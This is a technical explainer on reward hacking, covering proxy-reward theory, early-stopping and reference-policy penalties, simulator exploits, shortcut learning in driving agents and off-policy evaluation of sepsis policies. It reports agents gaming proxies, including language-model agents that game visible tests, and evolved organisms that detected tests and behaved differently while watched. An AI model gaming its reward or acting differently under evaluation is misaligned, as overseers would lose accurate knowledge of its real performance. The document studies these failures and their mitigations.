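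The three driving policies help explain why the condition is so strict. Suppose a designer knows that risk matters but not that its weight should be 20. If A, B and C are the only policies, any weight between about 11.4 and 40 ranks them correctly. But if the designer chooses 25 and the algorithm can make small, separate changes to progress and risk, it could move from B to a slightly slower and safer policy with progress of 6.78 and a risk of 0.09. The proxy rises from 4.50 to 4.53, but the true value falls from 5.00 to 4.98. Any weight other than 20 allows some change of this kind.

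Skalse and colleagues tried two ways of restricting the policies to sensible ones, keeping either those whose return is within a fixed margin of the best or those that are nearly deterministic. The theorem still applies to both sets because each contains an open set. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them differ in how often they take each action in each state, every true reward has some informative proxy that is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. For A, B and C, a risk weight of 40 gives such a proxy, with A and B tied at 3 and C at −7. The result guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and progress alone remains hackable on the same three policies.

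A finite set can also make it safe to leave something out. In one example, a robot can clean three equally valuable rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot would gain more from cleaning the attic than from cleaning the other two rooms. The omitted items must together matter no more than any single item that remains. By analogy, NAVSIM's first score could safely leave out driving direction only if driving the wrong way mattered no more than a rough ride.

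The theorem does not show how much harm hacking would do. In the example with a weight of 25, the loss was only 0.02. The theorem also does not show that a hackable proxy will be hacked. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that training would be very unlikely to find. To know which policies training will find, one has to examine how the policy changes during training.

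### The geometry of a training run

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this path geometrically. It represents each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward function therefore defines a direction, and maximising the return means going as far as possible in that direction. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The paper measures the disagreement between the proxy and true rewards by the angle between their directions within the space of the polytope. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically.

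A walker in a fenced field can represent the learning algorithm. The proxy is distance north, while the true goal is distance in a direction 60° east of north. The walker first heads due north, and each metre walked adds one metre to the proxy and half a metre to the true goal. It then reaches a fence that runs from south-east to north-west, and the only way to get farther north is to follow the fence north-west. Each metre walked now adds 0.71 metres to the proxy but subtracts 0.26 metres from the true goal.

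Training reaches many faces of the polytope, and each is a boundary that turns the path away from the direction of the proxy reward. At each turn, the true return may start to fall. The risk is greater when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is large. It also grows as training continues, because the same change in behaviour then increases the proxy return by less.

This suggests a rule for stopping early. If θ is the largest angle that the true reward could make with the proxy, training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

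(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R‖

Here J is the proxy return, η is the occupancy measure and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. The left side is the gain on the proxy per unit of change in behaviour. In the field, ‖R‖ is 1 and sin 60° is 0.87, so the threshold is 0.87. The walker keeps going north, gaining 1 per metre, and stops at the fence, where the gain would drop to 0.71. If θ were 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and the walker could safely go on.

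The rule requires an upper bound on θ, but the developer doesn't have the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but accurate assessment, such as expert judgement. A bound that is too high only stops training sooner than necessary, but the worst case with a bound that is too low is as bad as having no rule. The developer also needs the occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in a large environment.

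Stopping early can miss real improvements. The bound also allows a true goal 60° west of north, and for that goal the walk along the fence would have gained 0.97 metres for every metre walked. The walker still stops, because the rule is designed for the worst case.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the problem is in small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. These rates may not apply to cars or ventilators,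 since designers do not draw their rewards at random.

### Larger networks and sudden shifts

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested rewards that a designer might plausibly write. They used four simulated environments: motorway traffic with a few automated cars among human-driven ones, a city in a pandemic, a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they chose a true reward and one or more proxies, nine proxies in all. Some proxies gave a consideration the wrong weight, some substituted a different measure, and one covered only part of the road. They trained agents on the proxies, using networks that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

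| Environment | Proxy's departure from the true reward | True reward dropped | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
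| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks achieved a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. The change was abrupt in four of those five. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, a capability threshold at which the agent's policy changes qualitatively.

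The clearest example is a motorway with an on-ramp, where the true reward favours short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged from the ramp and slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the motorway than on the ramp, but the people on the ramp never finished their commutes. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen speed and commuting time improve together.

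The researchers varied capability in other ways. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. More infection testing gave the pandemic agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, the proxy put too little weight on smoothness. Longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not caused a drop.

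Training on a proxy can reduce the true reward even when the two are strongly correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each agent, once early in training and once at the highest proxy reward. In most cases it was strongly positive, even for agents that had already lost true reward. It was negative only for average speed in the on-ramp simulation.

Two of the five drops depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored badly because the true reward also counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see a reason for it. Many public health officials would accept that damage in return for those results.

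In the glucose simulation, an agent reads a patient's blood sugar every five minutes and decides how much insulin to give. The proxy was health risk, and the true reward was based on the expected cost to a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices the researchers assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment was more expensive overall, so these agents did better on the proxy and worse on the true reward.

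### Staying close to a trusted policy

Because the shifts came with little warning, Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each agent with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably. Their detectors measured how differently the two would act in the same situations. No detector worked on every task. The best one for the pandemic task would rank a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time, but only 57% of the time on one of the traffic tasks (guessing would give 50%). Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, which one of the researchers had labelled by their true reward.

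Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a trusted *reference policy*, such as an imitation of human drivers, both to define reward hacking and to prevent it. They consider the definition of Skalse and colleagues too restrictive to be useful, since almost no realistic proxy could satisfy it. They think designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in the behaviour the designers have in mind. Their definition therefore requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation, r, over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

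If B is the reference policy, choosing C counts as hacking because C's true value is 1 and B's is 5. If the reference policy's true value were 0.5, choosing C would count as an improvement, even though B would be much better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the earlier one and uses it to state a guarantee for its own method.

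To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ √χ², where λ = σ √(1 − r²)

J(π) is the proxy return, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares the occupancy measures of the two policies and is large when the new policy often reaches situations that are rare under the reference policy. The penalty grows as the correlation r weakens.

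They prove that the penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in units of its standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and divergence are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may be lower than under the reference policy. The proof assumes that the new policy only does things that the reference policy sometimes does.

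This penalty compares occupancy measures, whereas developers who train language models against a learned judge usually penalize differences in actions. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes almost the same actions. Over hours, the small differences add up, and the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy responds directly to the unusual blood sugar levels.

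Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in three of Pan and colleagues' environments. The traffic proxy was again average speed, and the agent again blocked the ramp. The pandemic proxy again left out political cost. For glucose, they reversed the roles, so that health was the true reward and the proxy emphasized saving insulin. The reference policies imitated a standard model of human driving, a mix of designed and actual government strategies, and a conventional insulin controller. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Values closer to zero are better.

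| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy made all three policies far worse than the reference policies they were meant to improve. The penalty on actions prevented this collapse in all three tasks but led to an improvement only in traffic. With the penalty on occupancy, the agents achieved about 84% of the possible improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The possible improvement is the difference in performance between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. A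 good pandemic policy may be too different from what governments have done for an agent to find it while staying close to their policies.

These results make the method look somewhat better than it is likely to be in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe. The occupancy penalty did work over a wider range of strengths than the action penalty, so choosing the exact strength matters less. The researchers also tuned the training so that hacking would occur without a penalty, so the experiments cannot show how often it would occur without that tuning. They also prove that in some environments the bound can never rise above zero, even though a better policy exists. In those environments the method still prevents hacking but cannot guarantee any improvement.

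### When more capable agents game less

More capable agents do not always game their scores more. For four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies, true reward did not fall as networks grew. On NAVSIM, RL reduced direction compliance less in the larger ReCogDrive agent than in the smaller one.

*SpecBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that write software. It compared how well their programs did on tests the models could see and on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but every model did worse on the hidden ones. This gap was smaller for stronger models, as judged by MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models. But the gap reflects lack of skill as well as gaming, since a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it cannot build a program that works in general.

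*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents built on language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. The agents gamed their scores, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this. The paper attributes the problem to capable models optimising proxies rather than to particular training choices.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of capability depends on which behaviour earns the most proxy reward. A program that works in general passes both the visible and the hidden tests, so a more capable agent can do well on both. In the motorway task, blocking the ramp produces the highest average speed, and a more capable agent is more likely to discover this.

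In the game Riverraid, a single proxy reward led to both outcomes. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own points as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better and shot less, and they earned more points because they survived to pass more checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which let them stay alive without shooting or flying anywhere.

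## How agents exploit simulators

The Riverraid agents that held their plane still while the game ran on had found a fault in the game. Such a fault can mislead training even when the reward function is exactly right, because the function also scores simulated events that could never happen on a real road or runway.

Write J_sim(π) for a policy's average return in the simulator, and J_real(π) for the average return that the same formula would give it in the real world. Then

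J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + [J_sim(π) − J_real(π)]

The learning algorithm can measure only the left-hand side. Improving the policy raises it by increasing the first term on the right, and moving towards situations where the simulator errs in the agent's favour raises it by increasing the second. A simulator that is accurate for ordinary behaviour gives only limited protection against this, because training also tries very unusual behaviour.

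A simulator can model the physics incorrectly or include other road users who do not react to the agent. Its test scenes can also be so alike that an agent can pass them by recognising one familiar object.

### Physics that gives energy away

The best-known physics exploits come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of designs or control programs in simulation, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat. They differ from RL but optimize a score in much the same way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes, some from the 1990s, from researchers who used these algorithms. The researchers told these stories because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often exploits occur.

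Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and rewarded them for swimming. His simulator computed motion with the Euler method, which divides time into small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each one. This worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when motion was fast.

Euler steps can add false energy to a simulation, and they add it faster when parts move quickly. When a simulated block swings on a spring at ω radians per second, each step of h seconds multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωh)², whereas a real spring would add none. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a block swinging at 2 radians per second gains about 4% in energy over one second, while the energy of one swinging at 20 radians per second grows about fiftyfold. Some of Sims's creatures exploited this error by twitching small body parts very quickly, and swam at unrealistic speeds. Others,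 bred for jumping, knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by adjusting the length of its time steps. It used short steps for robots with many cells, which it estimated to be less stable, and long steps for robots with few. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. The steps were then so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force. The energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

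Some exploits are harder to notice than a simulated creature swimming impossibly fast, because they look like success. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good program would stop the plane with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulated physics. The programs were braking so hard that the force sometimes exceeded the largest number the computer could store. The stored value then rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress.

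Feldt became suspicious because the problem had been solved too quickly. Researchers working with a simulated robot arm noticed a fault because evolution took five times as long after they modified the simulator. They watched the arm and found that its main motor was disabled. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot.

Fixing one fault in a simulator may only expose another. William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring them with a well-vetted energy model from physicists. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the algorithm found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

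Krakovna and colleagues argue that agents can exploit real systems as well as simulators, because the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, and designers make false assumptions about both. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In a real system, a traffic-routing agent might find a security hole in the routing software. The routing example is hypothetical, and the older exploits that did happen were in simple simulators whose particular faults people have fixed. Cheney's trade-off between accuracy and speed is harder to remove, since RL needs a great many simulated steps.

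### Traffic that follows a recording

A driving simulator with accurate physics can still score a plan wrongly because the simulated drivers don't react to it. In an *open-loop* test, software compares the agent's plan with recorded data, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, the agent's actions change the situations it then meets. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) lists non-reactive simulation as a separate category. NAVSIM belongs in that category because it replays recorded traffic.

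An agent in NAVSIM might plan to squeeze into a narrow gap in the next lane. Nobody cut in during the original recording, so the car behind the gap kept a steady speed, and it will do the same in the simulation. The agent avoids a collision if its car just fits. On a real road, the other driver might brake or swerve and create a new danger. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind penalise aggressive manoeuvres too little. They also think the tests over-reward defensive driving, since an agent that keeps away from everyone scores well for safety but may never get through dense traffic.

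An agent can also exploit reactive traffic by learning to force its way in front of simulated drivers if they always brake in time.

Wang and colleagues compared published results from NAVSIM and from Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, to see how much the choice of test matters. Of the 15 systems they listed, eight had both a PDMS and a Driving Score.

| System | PDMS (out of 100) | Driving Score |
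|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Three of the 28 pairs of systems swap order. SafeDrive falls behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, and SparseDriveV2 overtakes DriveSuprim.

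This is much better than the older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. For the seven systems with both measures, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the Driving Score, though the values in their table give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest Driving Score.

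Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to caution, but their own data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive has the best NAVSIM subscores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and they argue that CARLA then penalizes its careful driving for being slow. However, its progress subscore is 84.3, higher than that of either system that overtakes it in the rankings (81.8 and 82.3). They also took the Driving Scores from Bench2Drive's own protocol, which moves the penalty for slow driving to a separate figure. SafeDrive may still have lost points by running out of time, but something else could equally have caused the drop.

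The progress subscore alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the Driving Score, compared with 0.45 for the collision subscore. Multiplying progress by the collision and road subscores gives a correlation of 0.90, the same as the full formula, and so does adding progress and the road subscore. Eight systems are too few to show which formula is best.

They also cannot isolate the effect of missing reactions, because Bench2Drive differs from NAVSIM in other ways. It runs for longer than NAVSIM's four seconds, so small errors can build up, and it requires the agent to turn its plan into steering and braking. Zhu and colleagues found with three agents that a different way of executing plans can turn a gain into a loss. Repeated runs of one system on Bench2Drive differ by about five points, which is more than the gap between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. A strong correlation among existing systems does not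 guarantee that PDMS will be reliable for an agent trained to maximise it, because Pan and colleagues found strong correlations even for agents that had already lost true reward.

### Cones instead of obstacles

PlanT 2.0, a driving agent for CARLA, receives a list of the objects around it and their exact positions from the simulator instead of using a camera. Its developers can therefore edit a scene by changing the list and see how the planned path changes, without wondering whether the agent misread an image.

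*PlanT 2.0* started with a scene in which roadworks block the car's lane and the agent correctly plans a path around them. When the roadworks were moved to the opposite lane, the agent still planned to swerve. It also changed its path when they were moved off the road to the right. When only the large warning sign was left in the car's lane, without the cones, the agent planned to drive on as though the lane were clear.

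PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating the rule-based expert PDM-Lite, so it had no reward to game. Its error is *shortcut learning*, which means relying on a cue that accompanied the right answer in the training data. Roadworks in CARLA always look much the same, and in the training data cones meant the expert was about to change lanes. An agent could therefore reproduce the expert's behaviour without learning what an obstacle is.

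The agent learned another shortcut from the expert's caution. PDM-Lite pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the road is clear, so in its recordings a car at an angle to its lane always has a clear road. The researchers took four scenes with oncoming traffic and rotated the agent's car by hand. When they had rotated it about 10 to 15 degrees, the predicted speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the traffic was still coming.

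The agent also picked up a cue from the timing of CARLA's scenarios. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the agent at a moment that depends on the agent's speed. The agent had learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and slow down before any of them moved, which made the other car pull out later. When the researchers placed the agent less than six metres from the parked car, a position the expert had never been in, it predicted a speed of 36 km/h, which would cause a collision.

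Despite this, PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, higher than any earlier learned planner. The benchmark's test scenes contain the same kinds of roadworks and parked cars as the training scenes. On the long routes, its normalised score fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when the researchers left the test town out of the training data. They attribute the drop partly to the loss of variety, because that town had supplied almost 40% of the data.

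Agents trained on a score can use the same kind of cue. In one of the digital evolution anecdotes, simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring animals ignored the objects almost completely. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an animal could do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Randomising the order solved the problem.

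The cone tests were open-loop, as the researchers only looked at the paths that PlanT 2.0 planned. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) then let it and six other agents drive through altered scenes. When they removed the cones from the roadworks scenes, PlanT 2.0's combined measure of Driving Score and success rate fell from 100 to 0. It also made a full evasive manoeuvre for roadworks in a neighbouring lane and for a single mailbox on the centre line. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, relied on the warning sign instead, and its result fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the sign.

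### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a public contest in which agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributes the win to "aggressive and precise maneuvers" that the pilot could not match.

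DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) built the simulator at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. An open-source flight model calculated how the two aircraft moved, and the software passed their states to the agents. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset with a display meant to provide matching information, including the opponent's distance, relative altitude and closing speed. Current and former pilots helped design the display, but the pilot still had to read and interpret it, while the agent received its information directly.

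Aviation Today (2020) lists the agent's perfect knowledge of both aircraft, which no real fighter has, among the major differences from actual combat. In the article, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school who co-hosted the event calls the agent's aim "superhuman" and cautions that the simulation was far from real F-16 training.

Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent and stay there. Heron's agent won by flying at its opponents head-on and firing, in a contest the Center for Public Integrity described as "playing chicken". Pilots do not typically attempt this difficult shot.

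The head-on attack is hard to classify because it won the simulated fights, as the agent was meant to do, but may have depended on perfect information. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 200 metres per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 40 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay in receiving the opponent's position would matter. Testing the same agent with delayed or inaccurate positions would show how much of its advantage was skill. The attack also risks a collision, which is a more serious danger for a pilot than for a program in a simulator.

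DeMay and colleagues write that the trials showed agents could surpass human experts. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that the agent consistently beat a human pilot "in this limited environment". His narrower claim better fits the evidence, which was five fights against one pilot.

The AlphaDogfight trials were a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which planned to move agents from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-sized ones such as the F-16. Researchers later flew agents in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, a digital test environment used alongside the VISTA allows researchers to explore new behaviours quickly, and uncrewed test flights provide the final validation.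 The trials ended with a win in simulation, which is only an early step in this process. In flight, an agent also has to work with measurements that contain errors and arrive late.

### Changing the simulated world

Real flights are expensive, and most agents will continue to learn in simulators. Developers can make exploits less profitable by varying the simulator during training, an approach called *domain randomisation*. In each episode the software draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass or the delay of the brakes. The agent then maximises its average return over all the versions of the world:

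average of J_ξ(π) over the random settings ξ

When friction varies between episodes, an exploit that needs one exact value will fail in most of them. Training may still favour the exploit if its return is high enough when it works. Suppose driving as intended returns 20 in every version of the simulator, while an exploit returns 100 in a fifth of the versions and 5 in the rest. The exploit averages 24, so training for the average return will favour it. Training for the worst-case return would favour driving as intended, because its lowest return is 20 and the exploit's is 5.

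Randomising also does not help with a fault that all the versions share. Feldt's overflow would occur at any setting that allowed a large enough force. Designers vary only the features they think of, so a driving simulator with random friction may still contain traffic that never reacts.

In another of the digital evolution anecdotes, Charles Ofria's simulated organisms evolved to get round even a randomised test. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster, so his system measured each new mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing during the test. Ofria then drew the inputs at random, exactly as in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform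 the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could reproduce faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

Altering test scenes helps to detect shortcuts. Gerstenecker and colleagues' benchmark contains 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that the agents had not seen in training, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rate is the percentage of routes that an agent completes without an infraction.

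| Agent | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 |

On average, the agents lost 22.8% of their success rate. PlanT 2.0 had the highest rate on familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the altered ones. The size of the loss depended on the change. The four strongest agents coped fairly well when they only had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar. When a wall with a photograph of a road on it blocked the way, all four failed completely, including TransFuser++, whose laser scanner measures distance.

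An agent can fail on an altered route without having relied on a shortcut. The agents had rarely if ever seen the expert wait at a completely blocked road, so they may not have learned to do it. The cone test is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the agent already knew how to drive around roadworks. A small drop in score is not necessarily a good sign either. TCP's Driving Score fell by only 0.8%, but it started at just 24.7.

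The altered scenes also contain only changes that someone thought of, and they use the original simulator's physics and traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on their routes. Agents trained on them could memorize the new scenes as they did the old ones.

A second simulator, written independently, can expose faults in the first. Sims's twitching swimmers would probably have stopped gaining speed in a simulator that calculated motion more accurately. But if the two simulators disagree, developers still have to find out which is wrong, or whether the agent has merely failed to adapt to a harmless difference. To do that, they need to compare the simulators with the real system, as researchers did for an air traffic simulator.

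Two simulators that produce the same result may both be wrong in the same way. A second dogfight simulator with different flight physics could have reproduced Heron's victory while still giving the agent its opponent's exact position.

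## Scoring a treatment policy from past patient records

For a few tasks, such as insulin dosing, researchers can test a treatment policy on simulated patients. For other tasks, they have only hospital records, which show what clinicians did and whether the patient lived. To score a new policy from these records, they have to estimate how patients would have done under treatments that many of them never received.

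### Weighting the records

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. Many of its methods build on *importance sampling*, which weights each patient by how well their actual treatment fits the new policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate as

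V = (1/N) × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N)

Here N is the number of patients and R is a patient's outcome, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death. The weight w of a patient who went through T decisions is

w = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

In each bracket, π_e(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would give treatment a to a patient in condition s, and π_b(a|s) is the probability that clinicians gave it.

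This works well for a single decision. Suppose clinicians gave a drug to 100 of 400 patients in the same condition, and the new policy always gives it. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.25, or 4, and each untreated patient gets 0, so the 100 treated patients represent all 400. The estimate is fair as long as those 100 were otherwise like the rest.

The ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions, so the number of usable records falls quickly. If clinicians chose the policy's action half the time at each of 10 decisions, the chance that a record matches the policy at every decision is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 20,000 patients, about 20 would match, each with a weight of 1,024, and the rest would have a weight of zero. With 20 decisions, about one record in a million would match.

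An estimate from 20 patients is unreliable, since two more deaths would raise the estimated mortality by ten percentage points. The basic formula can also return impossible values. If 25 records happened to match and all 25 patients lived, it would give 128 on a scale that ends at 100. *Weighted importance sampling* prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N. It introduces some bias, which shrinks as the number of records grows, but it greatly reduces random variation.

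The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally reliable estimate. A common formula for it is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one record out of 100 has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4. When most weights are zero, the simplest approach is to count the records with nonzero weights.

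Gottesman and colleagues did this for a policy they had trained to treat sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Their test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the method is most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments.

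### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and his team described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how to balance the two.

The team trained it on 80% of 17,083 admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 states. Fluid and vasopressor each had five dose levels, which gave 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end, and it was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

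The team counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They used these counts to build a simple simulator of sepsis and calculated the best policy inside it. They repeated the process with 500 different clusterings and chose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, estimated by weighted importance sampling on the remaining 20% of the data.

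The final test used 79,073 admissions to other American units, with survival to hospital discharge as the outcome. The AI Clinician had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It would have given less fluid on average than they did and had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

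A value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of at most 8%, in a group where 16.4% died. If this estimate is right, the policy would prevent more than half of the deaths. That would be extraordinary for a change in the doses of two existing treatments, especially since the paper notes that every attempt to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed in the previous 10 to 15 years.

To avoid discarding most of their records, the team evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so that every record gets some weight. This helps less than it seems to, because over 10 decisions, the records that match the recommended action every time would still be expected to carry about 90% of the total weight (0.99¹⁰).

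Testing the chosen policy on the second set of hospitals guards against the possibility that it scored best of the 500 candidates by luck, but not against errors that both datasets share.

### When the untreated look healthiest

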